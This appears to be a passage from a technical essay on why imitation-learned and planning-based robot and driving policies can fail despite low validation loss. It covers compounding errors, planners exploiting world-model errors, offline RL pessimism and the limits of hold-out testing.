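| Next x | 1.2x + 0.3y + p | −0.95x + 0.3y + p |
| Next y | −0.3x + 0.6y + q | 0.6y + q |
| Expert's p | −1.2x − 0.3y | 0.95x − 0.3y |
| Expert's q | 0.3x | 0 |

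Both systems settle to zero without any input. In one step, each system's own expert brings x to zero and shrinks y to 0.6 of its size. If x is zero throughout the recordings made near this resting point, both experts choose p = −0.3y and q = 0. Both systems then respond identically, so the recordings can't be used to tell which system produced them.

The imitator must still respond to x, because its own errors will push x away from zero. A smooth policy is nearly linear close to zero, so its first input is approximately p = kx − 0.3y for some number k. Each step then multiplies x by 1.2 + k in system 1 and by k − 0.95 in system 2. To keep x from growing in size, k must be between −2.2 and −0.2 in system 1 and between −0.05 and 1.95 in system 2, so no value works for both. With the best compromise, k = −0.125, x grows in size by 7.5% per step in both systems and is 37 times as large after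 50 steps.

Both systems settle down on their own, but ignoring x does not make an imitator safe in system 1. Without control, y keeps x from growing there. The expert controls x directly, so its term −0.3y cancels this effect. An imitator that copies the term but has never seen the expert's response to x removes the restraint without replacing it, so x grows by 20% a step. The imitator could omit the term, but then it would not match the expert in the recorded states.

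Simchowitz and colleagues introduce the first small error by adding a separate region of states where the expert's action follows a complicated curve that the learner can only estimate. Half of the runs start there, and the estimation error moves x away from zero on the first step.

They also trained policies on a system built this way. During a single training run, the policy's loss on validation data kept falling while its performance in operation worsened. Taking random actions or no action led to smaller final deviations than any of the learned policies they compared, because neither disrupted the system's own stability.

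This worst-case theorem shows that such problems exist, but it does not imply that a typical robot arm or car is one of them. It is still a serious obstacle to certifying a policy from recordings alone, because policies with k = −1.2 and k = 0.95 get identical scores on the recordings described above, and each is excellent in one system and disastrous in the other.

When a system is unstable without control, deviations can double at every step, even if the expert keeps the system perfectly stable. This can happen with any learning method and any kind of policy it returns.

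### Ways to avoid exponential growth

The two-system argument depends on several conditions, and relaxing any one of them can break it.

More varied data is the most direct way to avoid this problem. One recorded state with x = 0.1 and y = 0 would identify the system, because the expert's first input would be −0.12 in system 1 and 0.095 in system 2. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if the expert's states are sufficiently spread out, ordinary behaviour cloning avoids exponential error growth once its error is small enough. The error in operation is then at most the test error times a factor proportional to T. This holds even for systems that would be unstable without the expert.

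A follow-up in plasma physics, *Online Imitation Learning for Stabilizing Vlasov–Poisson Plasmas* (2026), gives an explicit bound for linear systems. Let s be the standard deviation of the expert's states in the direction where they vary least. If the error on the recordings is e, the error in the policy's response to a deviation is at most e/s. With e = 0.01 and s = 0.1, the response to x can be wrong by at most 0.1, which a stable system may well tolerate. With s = 0.001, it can be wrong by 10. In the two-system example, s is zero, so there is no bound. Skilled experts make the bound weaker because they rarely let a deviation grow large enough to record.

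Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, therefore add random noise to the actions the machine carries out while the expert is in control, but record the actions the expert intended. The noise enters through the same inputs as a policy's errors would, so it pushes the system furthest in the directions where errors grow most, and the recordings show how the expert responds there. They prove that, for smooth systems that the expert keeps stable, the squared deviation in operation is at most proportional to T times the error on the mixed data. In a simulated running task, this method did about as well as DAgger, but it needed only one round of data collection and never ran an unfinished policy.

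Training on the noisy actions instead of the intended ones was catastrophic in the same task. Using only disturbed runs can leave an error that more data never removes, so Zhang and colleagues mix them with undisturbed ones. They also concede that random noise may be unsuitable for highly dexterous robots. It would clearly be unsuitable on a public road too.

Their other remedy is action chunking, where the policy chooses several actions at once and the machine carries them all out before the policy observes the state again. This can help when the system is stable by itself. Take the machine that shrinks deviations to 0.9 of their size and the policy that corrects by 0.2x in the wrong direction. Suppose the policy plans ten actions on the mistaken assumption that the deviation will halve at every step, so its planned corrections are 0.2x, 0.1x, 0.05x and so on. After ten steps the deviation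 is about half its original size, because the machine's own stability outweighs the dwindling corrections. If the policy instead observes the state at every step, it repeats the full mistake each time, and the deviation grows to 2.6 times its original size. In this example, chunks must be at least four steps long to shrink the deviation.

Zhang and colleagues prove a general version, in which the squared deviation stays within a constant multiple of the error on the expert's states, however long the run. This holds only if the machine executes the chunk; predicting ten actions but using only the first gives no such protection. On a difficult simulated task for a robot arm, executing slightly longer chunks greatly raised the success rate. That arm had a low-level controller that stabilized the system by tracking the commanded position. In the running task, which had no such controller, chunking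 was disastrous. The theorem also leaves out the delay in reacting to new events. A car at 20 m/s that executes one-second chunks can travel 20 m before it reacts to a pedestrian.

Simchowitz and colleagues describe some unusual ways to avoid their theorem's result, using policies outside the class it covers. Suppose x' = 1.1x + p or x' = −1.1x + p, and the learner does not know which. Choosing p = −1.1x cancels the deviation in the first system and makes it 2.2 times as large in the second, while p = 1.1x does the reverse. A policy that alternates between the two brings x to zero within two steps in either system. A policy that picks one at random at each step also succeeds eventually, with only a 1 in 1,024 chance of still being off course after ten steps, but in that case the deviation has grown to about 2,700 times its original size. The average looks good because the harm is concentrated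 in very few runs, but one of those runs could still end in a collision.

The same idea may partly explain why diffusion policies, which generate an action by gradually turning random noise into a plausible one, work well. Their randomness can vary from state to state, and in the experiments these policies drifted less than ordinary behaviour cloning. Simchowitz and colleagues call this evidence preliminary.

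### When actions can match exactly

A year earlier, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) reached a much more optimistic conclusion in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* They train the policy with the logarithmic loss, log(1/p), where p is the probability the policy gave to the expert's action. Language models learn to predict text with the same loss.

Their analysis looks at whole runs and asks how likely the policy is to depart from the expert at least once. If that probability is P and the total cost of a run can vary by at most R, the extra cost is at most RP. There is no further penalty for distribution shift, because the learner and the expert meet the same states until they first disagree. In the earlier example P is 63%, so the bound is 632, which beats 1,000 but would not reassure anybody. Foster and colleagues' real advance is to show how much data makes P small. With n recorded runs,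 N candidate policies and a deterministic expert whose policy is among the candidates, they prove that with 95% confidence

extra cost ≤ 8R × ln(2N/0.05) / n

The horizon appears only through R and, in some cases, N. N need not grow with the horizon if the policy uses the same parameters at every step, as nearly all modern policies do.

This bound can be applied to safety by giving each run that contains a crash a cost of 1, so that R = 1. With a million candidate policies, the right-hand side is about 140/n. With 140,000 recorded trips, the learned policy's crash probability exceeds the expert's by at most 0.1 percentage points. Lowering that limit to one in a million would take 140 million trips. Real neural networks can represent far more than a million policies, and nobody can be sure that a human driver's exact policy is among them. If the expert's choices are partly random, the guarantee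 weakens further, and making the error ten times smaller can take a hundred times the data.

In experiments with a simulated walking robot and the Atari game Beamrider, the gap between learner and expert did not grow with the horizon when the total reward had a fixed range. Foster and colleagues also prove that querying the expert during training, as DAgger does, cannot improve on their result in general. It can for particular kinds of policy, and they accept that it may help in practice.

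Foster and colleagues' bound is consistent with the exponential results because it requires a policy that can match the expert's action exactly. That is reasonable when the policy chooses between "left" and "right" or picks a word, but with continuous actions, a policy that brakes at 3.216 m/s² when the expert brakes at 3.217 has departed from the expert. Simchowitz and colleagues show that a learner can estimate a continuous policy ever more closely and still have no chance of an exact match, which makes P equal to 1 and the bound uninformative. However, their theorem describes the worst case, and the walking robot also had continuous actions, so exponential growth is not inevitable.

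Many recent robot policies turn continuous actions into discrete ones. The toy car's braking range, for instance, could become 256 levels about 0.03 m/s² apart. In *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, Cao and Xie (2026) show that the rounding error adds a performance loss that grows only as a power of the horizon if two conditions hold. The system must be stable around the expert's runs, and the policy must give nearly the same probabilities to its actions in neighbouring states. They also show that ordinary smoothness of a deterministic policy still permits exponential growth. A learned scheme for grouping actions can have a small rounding error on the expert's data and still violate the second condition, whereas evenly spaced levels behave better.

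### The assumptions that separate good news from bad

| Result | What it assumes | Growth with the horizon T |
|---|---|---|
| Ross and Bagnell | known error rate on the expert's states, no recovery | up to T² |
| Ross and colleagues, DAgger | expert labels the learner's states, mistakes are quick to repair | up to T |
| Foster and colleagues | exact matches are possible, expert is among the candidates | none if total cost has a fixed range |
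| Simchowitz and colleagues | continuous actions, smooth imitator, narrow data, unknown system | exponential in the worst case |
| Zhang and colleagues, chunks | system is stable without feedback | none |
| Zhang and colleagues, noise | smooth system, expert keeps it stable | up to T |
| Cao and Xie | discretised actions, stability, suitable smoothness | a power of T |

For a policy that makes small continuous errors, the outcome depends mainly on whether the system corrects small deviations from the expert's path by itself and whether the data show how the expert would correct them. For a policy with discrete actions, it depends on how often the policy leaves the path and whether it can return. An error rate measured on the path can show at most how often the policy leaves it. Assessing the other factors requires knowledge of the machine or data from states that a good expert avoids.

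All of these guarantees are relative to the expert. An imitator that stays within 30 cm of the expert's path is safe if the expert always leaves half a metre of room, but it may hit something if the expert passes parked cars at 20 cm. Most of the bounds are also on average deviation, so they limit how often large deviations occur but don't rule them out.

The relationship between validation loss and failure can also depend on a robot's low-level controller settings. Many robots use a proportional-derivative controller, which pushes a joint towards its commanded position with a force that depends on stiffness and damping. In *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control*, Seo (2026) derives a bound on failure that multiplies the validation loss by an amplification factor, which depends on these two settings. The bound is tightest for soft, heavily damped controllers and loosest for stiff, lightly damped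 ones, so when two policies run with different controller settings, the one with the lower validation loss may be more likely to fail.

Seo optimistically assumes that the errors at different steps are independent. At a = 1, independent errors of about 1 cm partly cancel and typically add up to about 7 cm over 50 steps, whereas errors of that size that all point the same way, as predictor B's did, add up to about 50 cm.

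## Why planning with a learned model seeks out its errors

An imitating policy computes one action and carries it out. Other systems use a planner, which searches among several candidate actions or sequences of actions. The planner predicts the outcome of each candidate with a learned model, called a world model, and the system carries out the one with the best predicted outcome.

A planner ranks plans by the outcomes the model predicts for them. It can reject actions with bad predicted outcomes, which makes searching seem safer than acting on a single guess. But a plan can rank first either because it is good or because the model overestimates it, and a longer search finds more plans of both kinds.

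*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 163 works, lists this exploitation by the planner as a failure mechanism separate from errors in the model's dynamics. It calls an error decision-critical if it changes a safety-relevant feature of the decision, such as which plans are feasible or how they rank. Predictor B's error at 27 m in the braking example was decision-critical. The car encountered that error just by driving towards the obstacle, whereas a planner favours plans that look good because of the model's errors.

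### Choosing among noisy predictions

Suppose a car is about to pass a parked van and compares several steering plans, each of which would leave a gap of exactly 1 m. The model's predictions of the gap have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation σ of 30 cm. For any one plan, the prediction is right on average. The planner picks the plan with the widest predicted gap, and for that plan the prediction is too high on average:

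| Candidates | Average overestimate for the chosen plan | Average predicted gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 m |
| 10 | 1.5σ | 1.46 m |
| 100 | 2.5σ | 1.75 m |
| 1,000 | 3.2σ | 1.97 m |

The largest of 1,000 errors is typically about the size that a single draw would reach once in 1,000 attempts, or slightly more than 3σ for a normal distribution. The average overestimate grows slowly with the number of candidates, N. It never exceeds σ√(2 ln N), and raising it from 1.5σ to 3.2σ takes 100 times as many candidates.

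Economists call the same effect the winner's curse. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) describes classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00, in which the winning bid averaged $10.01. In other experiments, groups of six or seven bidders lost money, while groups of three or four made some profit. In decision-making, the effect is called the optimizer's curse, which *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) attributes to Smith and Winkler in 2006.

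The overestimate in the table does no harm, because every plan really does leave 1 m. Overestimates can cause harm only when some candidates are worse than others. Suppose one familiar plan leaves 1 m, which the model predicts exactly, and all the other candidates are unusual manoeuvres that would hit the van, with paths that overlap it by 20 cm. The model's errors on these manoeuvres have a standard deviation of 50 cm. An unusual plan beats the familiar one only if the model overestimates its gap by more than 1.2 m, which happens for about one in 120 of them. The planner therefore chooses a collision 8% of the time with 10 unusual candidates, 56% of the time with 100, and almost always with 1,000, even though the model is equally accurate in all three cases.

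Assuming that the errors are independent is a strong assumption, because similar plans tend to have similar errors. An error common to all the candidates can't change their ranking. Search also helps when the true values of the plans differ by much more than the errors do.

In *Goodhart in the Planner*, Bakshi and Bose (2026) derive a worst-case bound that does not assume independent errors. If the planner picks the candidate with the highest predicted score out of N, its true advantage over a random pick can fall short of the predicted advantage by as much as σₑ√(N − 1), where σₑ is the standard deviation of the error across the candidates. For 256 candidates this is about 16σₑ, whereas the best of 256 normally distributed scores is on average less than three standard deviations above the mean. The worst case is extreme, since almost all of the error has to be in one plan, but it means that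 a small average error cannot by itself guarantee that search helps.

### Overestimated action values

Reinforcement learning can make the same selection without an explicit planner. Q-learning, a standard method, adjusts its estimate of the action value Q(s,a) towards the target

r + γ max over a' of Q(s',a')

where r is the immediate reward, s' is the next state, and γ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. The maximum tends to pick an action whose value is too high. If ten actions are equally good and their errors are spread evenly between −ε and ε, the maximum is too high by 0.82ε on average.

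van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, point out that a uniform overestimate would leave the policy unchanged. In practice the size of the error varies, and each inflated value enters the target for the state before it, so the error spreads backward. In two Atari games with extreme overestimates, the agent's scores dropped when the overestimation began.

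Their remedy is to choose the action with one set of estimates and evaluate it with another. If the two sets have independent errors, an action that the first overrates by chance is no more likely than any other to be overrated by the second. In the neural-network version, Double DQN, the second network is an older copy of the first, so their errors are related. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) therefore describes the bias as only partly reduced.

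An agent that can experiment can also correct its estimate of an overrated action by trying it and receiving a poor reward. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent cannot do this because it learns only from a fixed set of recordings. Learning from recordings is attractive where experiments are dangerous, but the network still outputs a value for actions that nobody in the recordings took. If every recorded driver braked hard near an obstacle, the network extrapolates the value of coasting there from other situations.

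Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) named this problem extrapolation error in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*. In one experiment, two agents learned to control a simulated hopping robot using the same algorithm and the same data, but only one had chosen the actions that produced the data. The other did much worse in every trial. In another experiment, an agent trained on a million recorded steps from an expert soon learned to take actions the expert had not taken, and its value estimates diverged. The expert data did not prevent this because the maximum kept selecting actions outside it.

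### Pessimism and its price

The usual remedy is to lower the estimated value of actions that the data cover poorly. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that subtracts a penalty from each estimated value in proportion to its uncertainty. In the van example, suppose the planner subtracts two standard deviations, or 1 m, from the predicted gap of every unusual plan. It then chooses a plan that leads to a collision only if the model overestimates that plan's gap by at least 2.2 m. With 1,000 unusual candidates, the chance of choosing such a plan falls from almost 100% to about 0.5%.

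This works only if the planner has an accurate estimate of the model's uncertainty. If it uses too low an estimate of the standard deviation, such as 20 cm, it subtracts only 40 cm, and the chance of choosing a collision is about 50%. Underestimates this large do happen. A common way to estimate uncertainty is to train several models and measure how much their predictions disagree, but models trained on the same data share many of their errors. In Bakshi and Bose's tests, disagreement underestimated the true spread of errors by a factor of up to 2.8.

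When pessimism works, it greatly reduces the data required. According to *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025), the recordings need to cover only one good policy well, whereas methods without pessimism need good coverage of every policy they might choose.

Conservative Q-learning applies the idea without estimating uncertainty separately. During training, it lowers the estimated values of actions that the current policy favours and raises those of actions in the recordings. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) proves that, if this push is strong enough, the estimated value of a policy is unlikely to exceed its true value in the recorded states. On many benchmark tasks, the method earned two to five times the reward of earlier methods. However, the simplest version of the proof assumes that the people or programs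 that made the recordings had some chance of taking every action, so it does not cover actions they would never take. The proof also does not bound the chance of a crash, because the value it bounds is expected reward.

A pessimistic agent may reject good actions. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that pessimistic methods tend to underestimate values excessively. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, illustrate the problem with two slot-machine arms. The data cover only the first, which pays out half the time. A sufficiently pessimistic agent always pulls that arm, even if the other pays out every time. In their alternative, the agent considers many models consistent with the data, briefly tries the unknown arm, and then settles on the better one. Over 33 benchmark datasets, this method was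 about as good as the leading pessimistic methods, and it set new records on seven. But a bad pull loses only one reward, while trying an unfamiliar manoeuvre beside a van could cause a collision, so when safety matters it is often better to risk rejecting a good action than to try an unknown one.

Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026) prove in *Generalization in offline RL* that a very pessimistic value function can generalise better than a mildly pessimistic one when only the very pessimistic one respects the symmetries of the task.

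A method that is pessimistic only where data are thin can also miss danger in states the data cover well. Suppose a supervisor stops a robot whenever it is about to hit something. The recordings contain many states just before a collision but no collisions, so all of the data look safe, including states from which the robot could no longer have stopped by itself. The toy car at 24 m and 20 m/s is in such a state. Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, address this by simulating what would have happened next. A language model turns a written description of the hazard into a rule that also counts nearby states as unsafe, and a learned model continues the recorded runs until some of them break the rule. The method greatly reduced violations in simulated tasks. Its strongest theorem assumes that the learned models' predictions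 always include the true next state, which Xue and colleagues concede is rarely true.

### When longer searches give worse plans

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured how a plan's success rate changes as the search continues. In one task, an agent must reach a goal through a door in a wall. In each round, the planner samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 with the best predicted scores and samples new ones around them. The researchers carried out the current plan after every round. It succeeded on 56% of problems after 11 rounds, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, although its predicted score kept improving.

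The test was repeated on 13 combinations of world model, task and planner. In seven of them, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8%.

The cause in the wall task was a fault in the training data. The agent moved two units per unit of action in the images but only one in the stored positions. The world model learned both rates with a normal validation loss, and the planner found oversized actions that exploited the mismatch. Retraining with corrected positions raised success from 39% to 82%. A less demanding remedy, which reached 76%, uses a small network to infer the movements that would produce the predicted states, then penalises plans whose actions don't match. Replanning partway through also helped. With searches limited to 10 rounds, the original planner solved 88% of problems by its second plan.

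Errors in judging outcomes can cause the same trouble as errors in predicting them. Bakshi and Bose gave planners an accurate simulator but a learned scoring model, trained on choices between pairs of robot movements. Some choices came from people and others from a program that usually picked the better movement. One scorer trained on human choices matched 97% of the held-out choices. When a planner searched hard for high scores from this model, a robot arm failed to open a drawer in all 20 runs, though the imitation policy that the search started from had opened it in 10 out of 10. Another scorer, trained on 500 of the program's choices, had a held-out accuracy of 88%, but its scores for the planner's own proposals correlated at only 0.07 with the true results.

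Labeling the planner's own movements was the most effective remedy. In the drawer task, using half of the 500 program labels this way raised the average return from 504 to 834, still below the imitating policy's 898. On a window-opening task, however, search helped at every number of program labels that Bakshi and Bose tried.

Some other evidence is also less alarming. *Back on Track* (2026) keeps candidates close to the actions a trained policy already prefers, and reports that this reduces exploitation of the world model without eliminating it. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) found that all the planners overestimated their returns by similar amounts, and found no evidence that a combined gradient and sampling planner exploited the model more than sampling alone. A plan may also fail because of the search rather than the model, and a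 better search with the same model might have succeeded. *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (2026) proposes measuring these two sources of failure separately.

### Seventy-five candidates and an imperfect verifier

The most direct evidence on safety comes from robots that choose among actions sampled from a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. In best-of-N selection, the model proposes N short action sequences and a verifier picks one. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this method on 60 simulated manipulation tasks, with up to 75 candidates per decision and ten runs per setting. The robot had to finish each task while following rules about how to grasp objects and without touching obstacles or simulated human hands.

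Khattar and colleagues compared an accurate verifier with three faulty ones. Each verifier simulated five steps of each candidate action, then gave equal weight to safety and progress. One faulty verifier added errors with a standard deviation of 10 cm to predicted object positions, another made the simulated arm respond too weakly, and the third made it respond too strongly. The robot always acted in the accurate simulator, so these faults could affect only the choice of action.

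| Selection | Safe completions | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| One sample, no selection | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| Best of 75, faulty verifiers | 47.0% | 9.1% |
| Best of 75, accurate verifier | 49.8% | 4.5% |

On average, selection with a faulty verifier was slightly better than no selection, but it missed most of the possible reduction in violations. Some groups of tasks got worse with more search. In the hardest tasks near people, with the verifier that exaggerated the arm's response, going from 30 to 75 candidates reduced safe completions from 82% to 70% and raised violations from 10% to 18% (from five to nine of 50 runs). Khattar and colleagues acknowledge that they chose these examples after seeing the results.

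Discarding every candidate with a predicted violation, then taking the one that makes the most progress, does not prevent unsafe choices. When this rule was applied to saved decisions from 400 runs with noisy object positions, it chose an unsafe action at 95 decisions with 5 candidates and at 161 with 75. Every one of those actions had passed the safety check. The larger set contained more actions that the verifier wrongly classified as safe, and some of them made excellent progress. A stricter rule based on the same predictions cannot identify them.

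The rise from 95 to 161 may overstate the effect of search a little. At 268 decisions, the rule found nothing that looked safe among 5 candidates, and the count of 95 leaves these decisions out. With 75 candidates it always found something, so the count of 161 covers these decisions too, and they may have been harder. The saved decisions also came from runs under the original scoring rule, so they don't show which states a robot that always put safety first would reach.

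Choosing randomly among the high-scoring candidates, with higher scores more likely to be picked, helped modestly. With the verifier that exaggerated the arm's response, this method raised safe completions from 47.8% to 52.2% and cut violations from 9.5% to 7.2%. Adjusting the weights on safety and progress improved results in some settings and worsened them in others. Khattar and colleagues tested one robot policy with artificial verifier errors, entirely in simulation, and they call for tests with real robots and learned verifiers.

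### Measuring the error during operation

A robot can check some of its predictions shortly after making them. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, use this to correct a learned safety value, which estimates how close the system will come to failure if it acts as safely as possible from now on. Training this value in a faulty world model can make it too optimistic. Their method works as follows:

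1. The world model predicts its next internal state, a compressed description of the scene.
2. When the next camera image arrives, the system infers the state from it and measures the distance from the prediction.
3. Recent distances set a radius around the next prediction, with an upper limit from earlier calibration runs.
4. The system searches within that radius for the lowest safety value. If this is below a threshold, a safety filter replaces the planned action with a backup.

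How pessimistic Cao and Bansal's method is depends on the prediction errors the system has just observed. In a simulated test, a car entered a slippery zone where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. A rival method that uses several models detected nothing unusual because the models' predictions still agreed, and the car crashed. Cao and Bansal's method steered the car away from the obstacle because the difference between prediction and observation rose sharply.

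Another 480 runs used a real robot arm that had to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. The runs replayed recorded movements, some of which would miss without intervention. When conditions matched the training data, every method prevented a significant number of these misses. When the camera images were ten steps old, the best rival prevented half as many as the new method. In a separate simulated task, the new method's extra caution left more attempts unfinished, which is usually better than an irreversible failure.

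The accompanying theorem limits how often the prediction error exceeds the radius, not how often the robot fails. For a ten-second run with the tomato experiment's settings, it guarantees with 75% probability that the error exceeds the radius in at most about 56% of steps. Even this guarantee assumes that the run resembles the calibration runs, but the filter's interventions can make it different. Cao and Bansal state that their method is reactive and offers no formal guarantee of safety. For example, a car travelling at 20 m/s that first meets ice 27 m from an obstacle may not have time to measure its error and respond.

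## What a hold-out test measures and what it leaves out

A robot that measures its own prediction errors during operation, as Cao and Bansal's does, may detect them too late. Developers would rather find them beforehand, usually with a hold-out test on recordings kept out of training. The test takes few resources, puts nobody at risk and comes with a mathematical guarantee about average loss. Inferring safety from that guarantee requires several more assumptions.

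### What the test proves

Suppose the developers of a pedestrian detector score it 1 for each pedestrian it misses and 0 for each one it detects. They test it on n samples drawn independently from some distribution, such as all the pedestrians who crossed in front of their recording cars last year. The measured average will differ a little from the true average, which is the loss they would get with unlimited samples from the same distribution. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, the chance that the two differ by t or more is at most 2exp(−2nt²) for any loss between 0 and 1. Setting this equal to δ and solving for t gives the guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ,

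|measured average − true average| ≤ √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

With 10,000 samples and δ = 0.05, the margin is about 0.014. If the detector misses 2% of the pedestrians in the test, it very probably misses less than 3.4% of those in the distribution. Making the margin ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many samples.

The formula doesn't depend on the number of model parameters or possible states. Ten thousand samples give the same margin for a straight line as for a neural network with billions of parameters. This is a strength because nobody can test every state, and it is very hard to prove anything about the inside of a large network.

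A large hold-out set can contain few independent samples. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (Cowling, 2026) scored robot-arm policies on 13,372 held-out video frames, but these came from 25 demonstrations, and neighbouring frames are nearly identical. For a loss between 0 and 1, the margin of error would be 0.012 with 13,372 independent samples and 0.27 with 25. Cowling sensibly calculates the uncertainty from differences between demonstrations rather than between frames.

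Which data to hold out also depends on what will be new when the model is used. Keevers (2019), in *Cross-validation is insufficient for model validation*, gives the example of predicting students' marks at several schools. Holding out random students shows how well the model predicts marks for new students at schools it already has data on. Finding out how well it would do at a new school requires holding out whole schools. A robotaxi company that plans to enter a new city has the same reason to hold out whole cities. If it holds out random frames instead, the test result will not show that anything is wrong.

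The developers must also finish the model before they test it. If they test m models and pick the best, they select partly for lucky errors, just as a planner does. A margin that holds for all m models at once is √( ln(2m/δ) / (2n) ), which is only 0.023 for 1,000 models and 10,000 samples. This formula assumes that they chose all the models in advance. It no longer applies if they look at the results, adjust the model and test it again on the same data, because information then leaks from the test set into the model.

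Even a perfect test only bounds the average loss on the sampled distribution. To conclude that a policy is safe, its developers need four more premises:

- The states the policy meets in use match the sampled ones.
- Average error tracks harm.
- The test set contains the dangerous situations.
- The error on single steps predicts the outcome of a whole run.

### When conditions change

In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman made an influential case for judging models by their accuracy on test sets. He wrote that the theory assumes only that the data are drawn independently from an unknown distribution. Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Comprehensive OOS Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms with Statistical Decision Theory*, suspect he meant the distribution that the predictions are about, and note that people have since often relied on test sets without even this assumption. The statistician David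 Cox replied to Breiman that a black-box method may be preferable when new cases are directly similar to the old ones, but that prediction becomes more and more tentative under quite different conditions, and Breiman agreed.

The premise is reasonable for uses that fit Cox's description of similar cases. For example, a camera that inspects one type of part on a production line, under fixed lamps, records nearly the same distribution of images every day, and its output does not change which parts arrive next.

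The conditions in which a model is used can change without affecting its hold-out test result. Keevers cites Google Flu Trends, a model that predicted influenza outbreaks accurately for several years and then suddenly got their timing and intensity wrong. In Cowling's study, room lighting affected whether the robot moved. The demonstrations took place at about 500 lux and most of the robot's own runs at 117 to 394 lux. One kind of policy started moving in 16 of 50 runs in brighter light, compared with 2 of 50 for the same trained models in the dimmer room. The held-out demonstrations could not reveal this effect because they had the same lighting as the training data.

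A hold-out test assumes that the policy's inputs in use will come from the same distribution as the test data. When a policy trained by imitation runs in closed loop, its own mistakes can break this assumption by changing the inputs it sees next, even if the road, the weather and the camera stay exactly the same.

Dominitz and Manski would replace the usual test with a calculation that covers every possible pairing of the population the data came from with the population the predictions are for. They favour methods with a small maximum regret, where regret is how much worse a decision turns out than the best one for that population. This approach makes the assumption explicit but doesn't remove it, because someone still has to list the possible populations, just as a certificate needs a list of permitted disturbances. They acknowledge that the calculation is often very demanding.

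### Big errors that don't matter and small ones that do

In the braking example, predictor B's mean error was about one-thirteenth of predictor A's, yet the car crashed with B and stopped safely with A. So a lower average error does not always mean less harm. Average error is a better guide when the models are similar. If two versions of a model make errors in the same kinds of situation, the version with smaller errors is probably safer.

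*Critical Interval MSE* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for both points from simulated robot arms. It reports the rank correlation between error and success, which is −1 if lower error always goes with higher success, 0 if there is no relationship, and +1 if lower error always goes with lower success. The correlation was −1 for five versions of one model that differed only in how long they had trained. It was +0.90 for five versions trained on different amounts of data, so the versions with lower error mostly did worse.

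They explain this with the example of a robot that moves a bottle. To grasp the bottle, the robot must line up its gripper precisely with the bottle's mouth, which takes only a moment. While carrying the bottle, it can lift it higher or lower than the demonstrator did without affecting the result. Carrying accounts for most of the average error because it takes up much of the recording and produces the largest differences from the demonstrator.

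Huang and colleagues therefore measure the error only where it is likely to matter:

1. An AI agent watches the video of each held-out demonstration and marks the critical intervals, such as grasping or inserting an object.
2. The policy's predictions go through the same smoothing that the robot would apply in operation.
3. The comparison with the demonstrator allows for small differences in timing.
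4. Only errors inside the critical intervals count.

Across 27 policies, this strengthened the rank correlation from −0.61 to −0.87, and most of the gain came from the intervals. The policy with the lowest ordinary error had a success rate 42.5 percentage points below that of the best policy, which ranked first on the new measure.

The same idea works in the braking example. A test that covers only gaps of 20 to 30 m would rank the two predictors correctly, because A is exact there and B is 3 m off. But choosing that range requires knowing the car's stopping distance, and the critical gaps would be shorter at 15 m/s.

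Critical intervals help less in some settings. When Huang and colleagues changed the background and the table's texture, the new measure ranked the policies only about as well as ordinary error did, with correlations of −0.66 and −0.68. It was still better for picking a single policy. The policy it picked had a success rate 1.4 percentage points below the best, compared with 12.5 for ordinary error. In a real-world task, pulling out a plug in unfamiliar surroundings, both measures had a rank correlation of +0.40, though the test compared only four policies. One likely reason is that the held-out demonstrations came from different operators than the training data, so a policy could score badly for not matching an operator's style. The intervals also come from successful demonstrations, and the agent marks them mainly for their effect on the task.

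Even at a critical moment, two errors of the same size can have very different consequences. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) gives the example of a car that merges into the left or right lane. The two manoeuvres can be equally far from what the human driver did, but one may be safe while the other hits another car.

Aich and colleagues give more weight to errors on frames where the model is uncertain. They estimate uncertainty by running the network several times with random parts switched off and measuring how much its output varies. In the driving simulator CARLA, they compared the weighted error with a driving score that combines route completion with penalties for collisions and other violations. Across 82 variants of a driving model, the strength of the correlation was 0.69, compared with 0.61 for the best existing measure. A correlation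 of 0.69 accounts for about half of the variation in driving score.

Some of the variants were copies of a model with 10% to 30% of its units switched off, which might favour a measure that also switches units off. But the correlation was similar, at 0.67 and 0.73, when the researchers used one model's uncertainty to weight the errors of every variant. Results were more mixed in tests with small real vehicles. On longer outdoor routes, ordinary error in steering and speed correlated better with the driving score than the weighted error did. Weighting by uncertainty would also do little to expose a model that is confidently wrong, and Zoox described the fault behind its April 2025 collision as this kind of error.

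### An arm that never left its rest pose

Aich and colleagues point out that recordings of real driving are almost entirely uneventful. If a dangerous situation makes up one frame in 10,000 and the model gets every one of those frames wrong, the average error rises by only 0.0001. Reducing the test's margin to 0.0001 would take about 184 million independent samples.

Developers can avoid most of this problem by building a separate test set for dangerous situations. With 10,000 independent examples of pedestrians stepping out from behind parked vans, they could measure the error rate in that situation to within 1.4 percentage points. This is the best way to make the premise true, but it works only for situations the developers have thought of and can record.

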